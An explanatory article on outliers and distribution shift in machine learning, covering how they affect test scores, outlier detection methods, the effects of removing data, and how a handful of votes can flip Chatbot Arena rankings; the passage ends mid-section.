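# Outliers and distribution shift in input data: effects on testing a model and on trust in its outputs

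## What outliers and distribution shift are, and why a test score depends on them

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Before relying on a model, people test it on inputs that were not used to train it and report a score, such as the share of its outputs that are correct. The score measures performance on inputs like those in the test, and outliers and distribution shift limit how well it predicts performance on other inputs. An outlier is a data point that differs greatly from the rest of its dataset, such as an X-ray scanned upside down. Distribution shift is a difference between the population of data used to train or test a model and the population of data it receives in use. For example, a hospital's patients may be twenty years older on average than the patients whose X-rays were used to test the model,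 though each of their X-rays may look ordinary.

### Outliers

The ISO standard *Statistical interpretation of data* (2010) defines an outlier as a member of a small set of observations that "appears to be inconsistent with the remainder of a given sample". Whether a point looks inconsistent depends on what the analyst expected of the population. For example, a yearly income of two million lies far outside a bell curve fitted to ordinary salaries, but it can be consistent with a distribution that has a long upper tail.

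An outlier can have three origins. It may be a recording error, such as a reading from a damaged air quality sensor, an example from MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift*. It may be correct but rare, such as an albino animal in a collection of animal photographs. Or it may come from another population, such as a fox given to a classifier for dogs and cats, an example from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025). Inputs that an attacker builds to make a model fail also come from a population of their own.

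An outlier's value alone often does not reveal its cause. An air quality reading at ten times the usual level may mean a broken sensor or a wildfire. Deleting the reading repairs the dataset if the sensor was broken, but if there was a wildfire, it removes a kind of case that the model will encounter again, and a test on the cleaned data no longer covers it. The standard is slightly inconsistent on this point. A note to its definition excludes outliers from the genuine members of the main population, while its introduction lists rare observations among their causes and warns that outliers are "not necessarily bad or erroneous". The introduction is the better guide for judging a model, because a rare real case belongs to the population in which the model has to work.

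### Distribution shift and its three types

Write x for an input and y for its right answer, which the field calls the label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label in a population. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define shift as any difference between the joint distributions at two stages:

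P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y)

They use "test" to mean the environment in which the model will work, not the test set. The distinction affects how to read a score because developers commonly make a test set by holding back a random part of the data they collected for training. The training set and the test set therefore share one population, which may differ from the population in use.

The joint distribution P(x, y) can be written as either P(y | x) P(x) or P(x | y) P(y). Here P(y | x) is the probability of each label for a given input, and P(x | y) is the probability of each input for a given label. The types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

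In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes in frequency or in kind, while the right answer for a given input, described by P(y | x), stays the same. MIT gives the example of a self-driving car trained on the sunny streets of San Francisco and then deployed in snowy Boston. Pedestrians look different in the snow, but the car should still label them as pedestrians.

In label shift, the frequencies of the labels, P(y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, developers might train a spam filter on equal numbers of spam and genuine messages, then use it on incoming mail that is 90% spam.

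Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input, so P(y | x) changes. Before the pandemic, someone who watched many travel videos might well have bought a plane ticket next. In March 2020, someone with the same viewing history might have bought nature documentaries instead. A recommendation model that kept its old rule would have been wrong about inputs it had seen many times. The strict definition also requires P(x) to stay fixed, but MIT says that real cases with no change in the inputs are hard to find.

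Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found half a dozen names for shift in general and contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift". Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" to mean that new classes appear that were absent from training, such as the fox.

The types can also overlap. Suppose an image fully determines its label, as it nearly does for cats and dogs, and the share of dogs rises from 50% to 70% while cats and dogs look the same as before. This is label shift by definition. It is also covariate shift, because a larger share of the inputs are now dog pictures and each picture keeps its label. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes this overlap, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats it formally. Under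 the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), nobody can tell label shift from covariate shift by the data alone. Telling them apart requires knowing how the data arise. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the inputs determine the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They reserve "prior probability shift" for problems in which the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms.

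Distribution shift can occur because the world changes after the data is collected, or because the data was unrepresentative from the start. Using the model can also change the population. The textbook chapter imagines a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender bases its decisions on footwear, applicants notice and soon all wear Oxfords, which doesn't make them any more creditworthy.

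### What a test score estimates

A test score is an average over a sample, and its use lies in standing for an average over a population. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set the two quantities side by side. For a model f and a test set of n items, the empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the loss ℓ measures how bad an output is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R̂ is the error rate and accuracy is 1 − R̂. The quantity that people want to know is the expected error,

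R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(x, y) dx dy

which is the average loss over everything the population could supply. The density p(x, y) stands inside the integral. Change it, leave f alone, and R(f) can change. So a model has no accuracy of its own, only an accuracy on a population.

Freiesleben and Zezulka name three conditions under which the empirical error is a valid measure of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, so the model must not have been trained on them. The items must be independent samples from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). There must also be enough items. Independence between items is easy to lose without noticing. For example, 10,000 frames from one night's drive contain much less information than 10,000 independent images, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene.

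*Generalization in Classification*, from the same online textbook, uses probability theory to calculate how many test items are enough to measure an error rate. With n items, the standard deviation of the measured error is at most √(0.25/n). One standard deviation is therefore at most one percentage point with 2,500 items. With 10,000 items, two standard deviations are at most one percentage point, which gives roughly 95% confidence that the measured error is within one point of the true error. That calculation is exact only for very large samples. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size and bounds the chance that the measured error exceeds the true one by t or more at exp(−2nt²). It requires about 15,000 items for the same precision.

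These margins account only for random sampling error within one population. The chapter on distribution shift describes a startup, known to its authors, that was developing a blood test for a disease of mostly older men. Samples from healthy men were hard to get, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other factors besides the disease. A test set held back from the same samples would also have produced a near-perfect score, and a larger one would have narrowed the margin of error, but the score would not have applied to real patients.

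*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), presented in *New Report* by the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction for language models. It separates "benchmark accuracy", on the fixed questions of a test, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because a different choice of questions would have given a different result. In data from 22 models, some pairs could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so it doesn't measure how well a model answers other kinds of questions from users.

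### A score that falls while the model stays the same

Take an image classifier that is right on 95% of daytime images and 60% of night images. Its accuracy on any mixture is the average of those two figures, weighted by the share of each kind. If 90% of the test images show daytime scenes, the score is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

If the classifier then goes into a camera that works around the clock, and half its images come from the night, the same sum gives

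0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The model is unchanged, and it performs as well on day images and as poorly on night images as before. Only the mix of images has changed, which is a covariate shift, and each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of night images lowers accuracy by another 3.5 points. With 10,000 independent test images, the 95% margin of error around the first score would be about ±0.6 points, but the accuracy in use is 14 points below that score.

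The 91.5% score also doesn't distinguish this classifier from one that is right on 91.5% of images at any hour, which would keep its score in the new camera. Worse, the score can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose another model is right on 90% of day images and 88% of night images. It scores 89.8% on the test, below the first classifier's 91.5%, but on the half-and-half mixture it scores 89%, more than eleven points above the first classifier.

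Reweighting a score means recalculating it from the accuracy on each kind of image and the share of each kind in use. This works only if the night images in use resemble those in the test. If the new camera also has a scratched lens, the 60% accuracy on night images is out of date too.

### Unusual points and changed populations

Outliers and shift often occur together, and a stream of strange inputs may be the first sign that the population has changed. But either can occur alone. If one animal in 10,000 is albino, both in the training data and where the model is used, an albino will occasionally appear as an outlier without any shift. A sensor that fails once in a year of steady weather also produces an outlier without any shift in the weather.

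The reverse case, a shift without outliers, is easier to miss. In the day and night example, one test image in ten was already taken at night, so no image from the new camera has to look unusual compared with the test set. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a numerical example in which each input is a single number, clustered around −2 for one class and around +2 for the other. The classes start out equally common and then move to 30% and 70%. Every new point falls in an existing cluster, and only a count over many points would show the change. With concept shift, even a count may fail to show it. In the textbook chapter's example, all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". The pictures keep the same distribution but every label is reversed, so no inspection of the inputs, individually or together, could reveal the change.

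This is why a method for flagging strange inputs does not replace a method for comparing populations, and why neither replaces fresh labels.

### Trust in a model and trust in one output

A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic model needs to know how often the model will be wrong across the hospital's patients, which can be estimated by averaging over a representative sample of them. That average may be a poor guide for a doctor who needs to know whether a single result is right. For the classifier above, the 91.5% average understates accuracy on daytime images and greatly overstates it on night images.

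The two kinds of trust can diverge even when overall accuracy stays the same. For example, a spam filter might catch 90% of spam and let through 90% of genuine mail. Out of 1,000 messages, half of them spam, it puts 450 genuine messages and 50 spam messages in the inbox, so 90% of the inbox is genuine. If spam then rises to 90% of the mail, but each kind of message looks the same as before, the filter is still right on 900 of 1,000 messages. But the inbox now holds 90 genuine messages and 90 spam messages, so a message the filter labels genuine has only a 50% chance of being genuine.

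## Finding outliers in a dataset and deciding what to do with them

Outlier detection methods score how unusual each data point is and flag the points whose score passes a threshold. A flag means only that a point is unusual compared with the others. Whether to correct, keep or remove it depends on what made it unusual.

### Rules for a single column of numbers

The simplest score is the z-score, a value's distance from the mean in standard deviations:

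z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The three-sigma rule flags every value with a z-score above 3 or below −3. It assumes the values roughly follow a normal distribution. Even when they do, about 1 value in 370 lies beyond the threshold by chance, according to the website Statistics By Jim, so a column of a million correct values would produce about 2,700 flags.

In a small dataset, the three-sigma rule can miss an obvious outlier. Suppose a sensor gives the readings 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 100. The mean is 23.4 and the standard deviation is 31.0, so the z-score of 100 is only 2.47. It is this low because the reading of 100 raises the mean and inflates the standard deviation. The rule would miss even a reading of a million, because, as Shiffler showed in 1988, no value among n can have a z-score above (n − 1)/√n. That limit is 2.475 for eight values and stays below 3 for ten or fewer,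 so the rule can never flag anything in a dataset that small.

Outliers distort the statistics used to detect them, an effect statisticians call masking. Grubbs' test partly solves the problem by adjusting the threshold to the size of the dataset. For eight values, the threshold is about 2.13 at the 5% level, so the test does flag 100. But NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes it as a test for one outlier in roughly normal data. If the sensor fails three times and gives 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 100, 100 and 100, each 100 has a z-score of only 1.21 and the test flags none of them. In a NIST example, repeated Grubbs' tests stop at the first step without finding an outlier, while the generalized ESD test, which allows for several outliers, finds three.

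Another remedy is to measure the centre and spread of the data with statistics that outliers barely affect. A statistic's breakdown point is the share of the data that has to be bad before the statistic can become arbitrarily wrong. It is effectively zero for the mean and the standard deviation, since a single bad value is enough, and 50% for the median.

The interquartile rule uses the quartiles Q1 and Q3, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. It flags values below Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or above Q3 + 1.5 × IQR, where IQR is Q3 − Q1. For the original eight readings, the quartiles are 11.5 and 14.5 and the limits are 7 and 19, so the rule flags 100. The rule's breakdown point is 25%. When three of the eight readings are 100, Q3 becomes 100 and the rule flags nothing.

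*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* recommends the 1.5 × IQR (interquartile range) rule over the z-score for skewed data such as network traffic. The rule still produces many false flags when the data have a long tail. In an exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times, about 4.8% of correct values lie above the rule's upper limit, compared with 0.35% in a normal distribution.

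The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the values' distances from their median. The median of the original readings is 12.5, and the distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 87.5, so the MAD is 1.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable with a standard deviation for normal data and gives 2.22. The reading of 100 therefore lies 87.5/2.22, or about 39, scaled MADs from the median. The usual threshold is 3.5, from Iglewicz and Hoaglin's *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*. Even with three failed readings of 100, each lies more than 29 scaled MADs from the median. The method does not work when more than half the values are identical, as in a column of insurance claims per customer that is mostly zeros, because the MAD is then zero and every other value is infinitely many MADs from the median.

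### Several features at once

A point can be ordinary in every column but unusual as a combination. Many adults are 190 cm tall and many weigh 50 kg, but few are both. The Mahalanobis distance takes such relations into account:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ holds the mean of each feature, and the covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each feature and how much each pair varies together. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.9. Someone two standard deviations above the mean in both has a distance of about 2.1. Someone two above in height and two below in weight has a distance of about 8.9, although neither z-score is large enough to flag.

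The method assumes that the data form a single elliptical cloud. If there are two separate clusters, a point halfway between them can lie close to the overall mean and get a small distance, even if no other point is near it. Outliers can also distort μ and Σ enough to get small distances themselves, so robust versions estimate both from the most compact part of the data.

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed in 2008, makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It relies on outliers being few and easy to separate from other points:

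1. Draw a random sample of the data.
2. Pick a feature at random, and a random split value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Divide the points at that value, and repeat step 2 on each side until every point is alone or identical to the rest of its group.
4. Build many such trees and average the number of splits that it took to isolate each point.

The anomaly score is 2^(−h/c), where h is a point's average number of splits and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. A score near 1 suggests an outlier, and a score below 0.5 suggests an ordinary point. In the sensor example, the first split falls between 10 and 100, so it has an 85 in 90 chance of falling above 15 and isolating the reading of 100. That reading's score is about 0.8. The reading of 13 needs at least two splits, one on each side. The method works less well when outliers form a dense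 cluster, or when most features are irrelevant, because the random splits then rarely use the relevant ones.

The choice of comparison group can matter more than the formula. Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets*, looked for wrong crop labels in satellite data on fields, using embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a trained model represents each field. They tested detection by deliberately changing some labels. Isolation forest did no better than chance at finding them, because a wheat field labelled as maize still looks like an ordinary field. Their own detector compared each field only with nearby fields that had the same crop label, and flagged those whose anomaly score was more than four median absolute deviations above the local median. Randomly changed labels were 2.5 to 5 times as common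 among its flags as chance would predict. But when the researchers corrupted every label from one data source, this detector also did no better than chance, because it was comparing wrongly labelled fields with each other.

### How outliers distort a trained model

Many models learn by minimising squared loss, the square of the difference between the prediction and the answer, so an error of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1. If a model has to predict one number for all eight sensor readings, their mean, 23.4, gives the lowest squared loss, but it is higher than seven of the eight readings.

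A point with extreme inputs can do more damage. Take five points on the line y = x, at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and add a wrong one at x = 20, y = 0. The wrong point changes the slope of the least-squares line from 1 to −0.07. The new line passes within 0.6 of the wrong point, closer than it comes to four of the five correct ones, so a search for large errors after training would flag correct points instead. Statisticians use the term leverage for how strongly a point can pull the fit towards itself. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so it can reveal the wrong point here even though the error does not.

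Huber loss limits the influence of large errors. For an error r and a chosen threshold δ, it is

L(r) = ½r² if |r| ≤ δ

L(r) = δ(|r| − ½δ) if |r| > δ

The Huber loss grows quadratically for errors up to δ, like squared loss, and linearly beyond that. With δ = 3, the best single prediction for the sensor readings is 12.9, compared with 23.4 under squared loss.

This protection makes estimates less precise on clean data. If the errors are normal and δ is 1.345 times their standard deviation, the estimate needs about 5% more data to be as precise as one from squared loss. The drawback can be more serious when the data are correct but skewed. For example, an insurer may have many small claims and a few enormous ones, all genuine. A model trained with Huber loss would predict the typical claim well but underestimate the average claim, which the insurer needs for setting premiums.

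Huber loss also doesn't solve the problem of leverage. In the six-point example, the line with the lowest Huber loss still passes within δ/2 of the erroneous point for any δ, because the point's large x-value multiplies its effect on the slope.

Some training methods concentrate on the examples with the highest loss, to help groups that a model serves badly. *Contextures* (2025) reports that these methods are sensitive to outliers. In COMPAS, a reoffending-prediction dataset with 5,049 training examples, removing 1,000 high-loss examples greatly changed the performance of two such methods, though the paper warns that not all of the 1,000 were true outliers. Wrong labels and people from poorly served groups can both produce high losses, so loss alone is a poor reason to delete an example.

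### Correct, keep or exclude

If a flagged value is an error, the remedy is to replace it with the correct value from the original record. For example, a patient's age entered as 430 may be 43 in the paper file. If nobody can recover the true value, marking it as missing keeps the rest of the row usable.

An outlier that is a real but rare case should stay in the dataset. *Explainability Challenges in Medical AI* gives the example of an unusual heart recording that may indicate a rare arrhythmia. Deleting it would remove one of the few examples a model could use to learn the condition. When it is unclear whether a point is a rare case or an error, MIT suggests having an expert in the field review it.

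A point outside the intended use, such as a photograph of a fox in a dataset for telling cats from dogs, can be excluded. This is right only if the model will not receive photographs of foxes in use, or if the system can reject them. Otherwise, users will still encounter the problem that was removed from the dataset. The dataset's documentation should state that it covers only cats and dogs.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether an outlier is an error or a real value. *Transaxillar Impella Implantation*, a study of how surgeons learn to implant a heart pump, kept a few very high radiation readings in its main analysis because they might reflect difficult operations. It then repeated the analysis without two readings that a predefined rule had flagged. Reporting both results lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the doubtful points.

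### What removing data does to later accuracy

Removing outliers from training data often changes little. *CleanML* (2019) found mostly insignificant effects on classification and suggested that detection errors were one reason. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025) found that outliers had only a minor overall influence on models that predict software defects, compared with other data problems. In *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025), most models improved when the training data contained artificially added outliers.

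*A Data-Driven Framework for Predicting PHBV Biodegradation-Induced Weight Loss* (Kotzabasaki, Mindrinos and colleagues, 2026) tested outlier removal on models that predict how much weight a biodegradable plastic loses over time, using the interquartile rule to remove 36 of 1,040 training points. The table gives R², the share of the variation in weight loss that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

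| Model | Training outliers | Standard deviation of R² in cross-validation | R² on test set | R² on unseen samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Kept | 0.039 | 0.930 | 0.716 |
| Random forest | Removed | 0.015 | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| XGBoost | Kept | 0.040 | 0.931 | 0.829 |
| XGBoost | Removed | 0.014 | 0.897 | 0.856 |

Kotzabasaki and colleagues conclude that many of the removed points were real degradation behaviour, because performance on the test set fell without them. The results on unseen samples make this less certain. The test points came from the same degradation curves as the training points, so each removed point may have carried information about its neighbours in the test set. The unseen samples were whole curves that the researchers had held back, and removal slightly improved performance on them, though this set had only 167 points. Cross-validation, which repeatedly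 holds back part of the training data for scoring, gave much more stable results after removal. But the held-back parts had also lost their extreme points, which could account for some of that stability.

Removing outliers puts rare subgroups at particular risk because their members have few similar neighbours and so tend to look like outliers. A model may also depend on the few examples it has of them. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a penalty during training stopped an image classifier from memorising individual examples. The classifier then failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while results for larger classes were mixed.

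An average score can hide the harm that removing data does to some groups. *DRoP* (2024) examined pruning, the removal of training data to save computation, and found that one method removed the most data from classes on which the model was already weak, while average accuracy stayed high. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, filtered unusual training examples to make it harder for an attacker to tell whose data a model had learned from. They found that the uneven effect on minority groups was mild if the groups were large enough or the filter removed few points. The harm is therefore mainly a concern when groups are small and the filter removes many points.

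Removal can also help rare groups if it targets the right points. When Shah and colleagues cleaned their training labels, the gains came almost entirely from rare crops. The F1 score for millet in Southern Asia, which combines how many millet fields the model finds with how often its millet predictions are right, rose by 15 points. Removing only the most extreme points, or giving flagged points less weight, worked best, and removing every flagged point worked worst on average. *RCAP* (2026) reports that a class-aware pruning method achieved higher worst-group accuracy than training on all the data on three image datasets, even after removing 90% of the examples. The method kept most or all of the examples from minority classes and removed mainly examples from common classes.

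Filters on language models' training data raise the same issue. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on such models and tested the filters that developers use against harmful text. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination more underrepresented in the data. That finding concerns only the data, but *FineVision* (2025) describes earlier work that measured the accuracy of models trained on pairs of images and text. Keeping only English pairs raised scores on benchmarks centred on Western content but harmed performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

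A fair comparison of cleaning methods requires each method to remove the same amount of data. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) found on two image datasets that differences in the amount removed can be mistaken for differences in method quality. A useful control is to remove the same number of points at random.

### Why hard cases should stay in the test set

Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays, 50 of them unusual. A model is right on 912 of the 950 ordinary images (96%) and 20 of the 50 unusual ones (40%), so its overall accuracy is 93.2%. Deleting the unusual images raises the score to 96% without changing the model, and hides 30 of its 68 errors. If 5% of X-rays are also unusual when the model is in use, its accuracy will be 93.2%, and the cleaned test will not have shown that it fails on most of the unusual images.

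Errors can be just as concentrated in real data. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) evaluated predictions of how many kinds of fungi live in soil and found that the tenth of samples with the largest errors accounted for 39.7% of the total absolute error. These samples were also less like the training data than the rest. Deleting test points because they look unlike the training data would therefore tend to delete the worst failures.

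Filtering the data before splitting it can have the same effect. Recommender-system researchers often keep only users and items with at least five recorded interactions. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) found that this removed 86% of the users in a dataset from the review site Yelp. A test on the remaining data measures performance for the most active 14% of users and provides little information about performance for new users.

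Wrong labels in a test set need correcting, but a higher score after cleaning doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. Shah and colleagues rescored models they had already trained, giving flagged test points less weight, and the average F1 score across crops rose for 54 of 55 models. They point out that correctly labeled but difficult points could produce the same rise. An annotator who checked flagged points against satellite images found no clear false alarms among the crop labels, but could not judge a large share of them. People who check test labels should also review items the model got right, because corrections to the labels of its errors alone can raise the score but never lower it.

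To keep the test independent, developers should divide the data first, calculate the cleaning thresholds from the training set alone, and settle the rules before looking at the test set. *Development and validation of predictive models for the hemodialysis adequacy index (Kt/V)*, a study of dialysis patients, follows this order. It applied a three-sigma rule based on the training set's distribution and removed patients only from that set. Thresholds that depend on test data leak information about the test into training. If developers try several rules and keep the one with the best test score, that score partly reflects luck.

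In the crop study, Shah and colleagues reported the best of eleven cleaning treatments in each region, with gains of 1.2 to 3.4 points, and estimated the random variation between training runs at about 0.8 points. If that figure is a standard deviation and the treatments vary independently, the best of eleven treatments with no real effect would still appear to gain about 1.3 points on average. The smallest reported gains could therefore be due to chance, and the researchers call effects near the noise level suggestive.

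A rule fixed in advance can still be useful on the test set if it labels unusual points instead of deleting them. In the X-ray example, the developer could then report 93.2% overall, 96% on ordinary images and 40% on unusual ones.

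## How a few unusual test items can decide an evaluation result

A test item's influence is how much a reported result changes when someone drops the item and recalculates the result. In the X-ray example, dropping 50 unusual images raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so no single image had much influence. In some evaluations, though, one or two items out of thousands determine which model ranks first.

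### Why influence depends on the measure

When a result is an average loss R̂ over n items, dropping item i changes it by

(R̂ − ℓᵢ)/(n − 1)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on that item. For accuracy the loss is 0 or 1, so in a test of 1,000 items no single item can move the score by more than about 0.1 percentage points. An error in days or dollars has no upper limit, and squaring it makes a large error count for even more.

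Suppose two models predict how many days each of 100 patients will stay in hospital. Model A is off by one day for 99 patients and by 30 days for the last, who had a rare complication. Model B is off by two days for everyone. Accuracy here is the share of predictions within two days of the actual stay.

| Measure | Model A, all patients | Model A, without the last patient | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
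| Mean squared error | 9.99 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.29 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Model B has the lower mean squared error only if the test includes the last patient; otherwise model A does. Model A has the lower mean absolute error either way. The patient changes accuracy by only one point, because accuracy counts a 30-day error the same as a three-day error. The right measure depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. If a 30-day error means cancelled operations, the hospital may well want a measure that gives such errors a lot of weight, but it should then know that its choice of model depends on one patient.

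When models are scored by accuracy, a few test items can change their ranking while barely changing any model's score. If one model answers 912 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 911, dropping two questions that only the first model got right puts the second ahead.

### Searching for the most influential items

Dropping items one at a time from a set of n takes only n recalculations, but the number of combinations grows rapidly when several are dropped together. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that a dataset of 400 points has about a billion subsets of four. At one second per analysis, trying them all would take over 33 years.

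Their method gives each data point a weight, which is 1 if the point stays and 0 if it goes. It then calculates ψₙ, the rate at which the result changes as the weight of point n moves away from 1. These rates come from the original analysis, so nobody has to repeat it for every point. The predicted effect of dropping a set of points S is the sum

change ≈ −Σ ψₙ, for all n in S

To find the most influential set, an analyst sorts the points by ψₙ and takes the most extreme ones. The predicted effect of dropping them is a first-order approximation, which treats a curved relationship as a straight line. Repeating the analysis once without those points gives the exact effect. The worst possible set of that size changes the result at least as much, so the exact effect is a lower bound on the result's sensitivity.

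Broderick and colleagues applied the method to published economics studies. In a study of small loans in Mexico, one observation out of about 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative.

A result can be this sensitive even without outliers, and collecting more data does not solve the problem. For example, if a million values come from a bell curve with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the mean is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero. Dropping the highest 1% of the values still makes the mean negative, at about −0.007, although none of those values is unusual for a sample of that size. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of dropping a fixed share of the data depends on the spread of the values, which stays the same.

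Broderick and colleagues suggest keeping a sensitive result but treating it as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, so checking for sensitivity is also relevant to distribution shift.

### Two votes in Chatbot Arena

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* Rankings, applied this method to Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model i a score θᵢ and assumes that

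P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

For example, a model that leads another by 0.2 should win 55% of their contests. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. To handle ties, the site counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss.

The check for a pair of models, with i ahead of j, has five steps:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
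2. Calculate the influence of every vote on the lead, θᵢ − θⱼ. This includes votes on contests with other models, because they also affect the two scores.
3. Select the votes whose removal should reduce the lead most, up to a chosen share of the data.
4. Add up their influences to predict the new lead.
5. If the prediction puts j ahead, drop the selected votes, fit all the scores again, and report a flip only if the order really changes.

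To test whether first place can change, the researchers compare the leader with the other models, starting with its nearest rival, and stop at the first flip. This took under three minutes on an ordinary personal computer for about 50,000 votes. The final refit rules out false alarms. But the search can miss flips, because several votes may matter together even when none stands out alone, so finding no flip does not prove that a ranking is robust.

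For a given pair of models, an upset has more influence than an expected result because a vote's influence is proportional to y − p̂, where y is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and p̂ is the predicted probability of a win. When a model with a 95% chance of winning does win, the difference is 0.05. When it loses, the difference is −0.95, which gives that vote nineteen times as much influence.

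In a historical dataset of 57,477 votes, dropping two votes (0.003%) changed the top-ranked model. Both were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much smaller models, and removing them lifted it above GPT-4-1106-preview. One passage of the paper reporting this result says GPT-4-0125-preview was originally first, but removing a model's losses would not move it out of first place.

One of the two users had asked how to write Python code that other people could install. GPT-4-0125-preview gave detailed steps with working examples, but the user preferred a shorter answer from Vicuna-13b that broke off mid-sentence. The second user was a student looking for challenging C++ programming projects to put on a CV. GPT-4-0125-preview suggested projects such as a compiler and a memory allocator, but the student preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7b's list of general ideas, such as a chatbot and a shopping recommender.

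When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it favoured GPT-4-0125-preview both times. Broderick, in MIT News' *Study*, suggests that such users may have mis-clicked, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better. But a user may also want a short answer, and GPT-5.1 comes from the same developer as the model it favoured. As with the air quality reading in the wildfire example, we cannot tell from the vote alone whether it is an error.

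Deleting the two votes would not correct the ranking either. Even a model with a 95% chance of winning should lose one contest in twenty, so real data should contain some upsets. The search also selected only votes that hurt one model, so deleting them while keeping that model's lucky wins would bias the scores in its favour.

MT-bench, a set of carefully written questions with answers judged mostly by graduate students, was more robust. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and better questions explain the difference.

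Another possible explanation is a larger gap between the top models. When the researchers removed every Chatbot Arena contest involving the second-placed model, a flip took 38 votes instead of two. Removing the contests of the second- to fifth-placed models raised this to 63 votes, or 0.1% of the original total. That is still a much smaller share than on MT-bench, but Chatbot Arena spreads its votes over at least 45 models, so most votes have little effect on the top places. The number of votes is closer, at 63 compared with 92 on MT-bench.

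Careless voting cannot fully explain fragile rankings. The researchers also ranked basketball teams from 109,892 NBA games, whose results don't depend on votes, and removing fewer than 0.05% of the games changed the top team. When a language model replaced the human voters in Chatbot Arena, removing nine of its 49,938 votes was still enough to change first place.

### What confidence intervals already show

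A confidence interval describes how much a result would vary with a different random sample. The data-dropping check instead searches one sample for the votes whose removal would change the result most, and chance alone would rarely remove those two. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 votes, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they dropped 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97%. On every other dataset they tested, including MT-bench, dropping 1% at random never changed the top model.

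The figure of 77 also shows how small the lead was. Dropping 1% of the data at random typically shifts an estimate by about a tenth of its standard error. Since shifts that small changed the leader in 23 trials, the lead was only about 0.07 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it would have shown that the votes could not establish which of the two models was better. Someone who had already looked at that interval would learn little more from the two-vote flip.

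Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that account for confidence intervals. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. Dropping 29 votes (0.05%) still changed which models were in first place. The same kind of change required dropping 160 of 10,501 votes (1.5%) in WebDev Arena, which compares models at building web pages, and again 92 in MT-bench. These changes are less dramatic than a new winner, because a model can join or leave the first-place group when the end of its interval moves only slightly.

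One model's lead over another can be statistically significant and still depend on a few test items. Suppose model A answers ten more questions correctly than model B on a test of 1,000. The table shows two ways this could happen.

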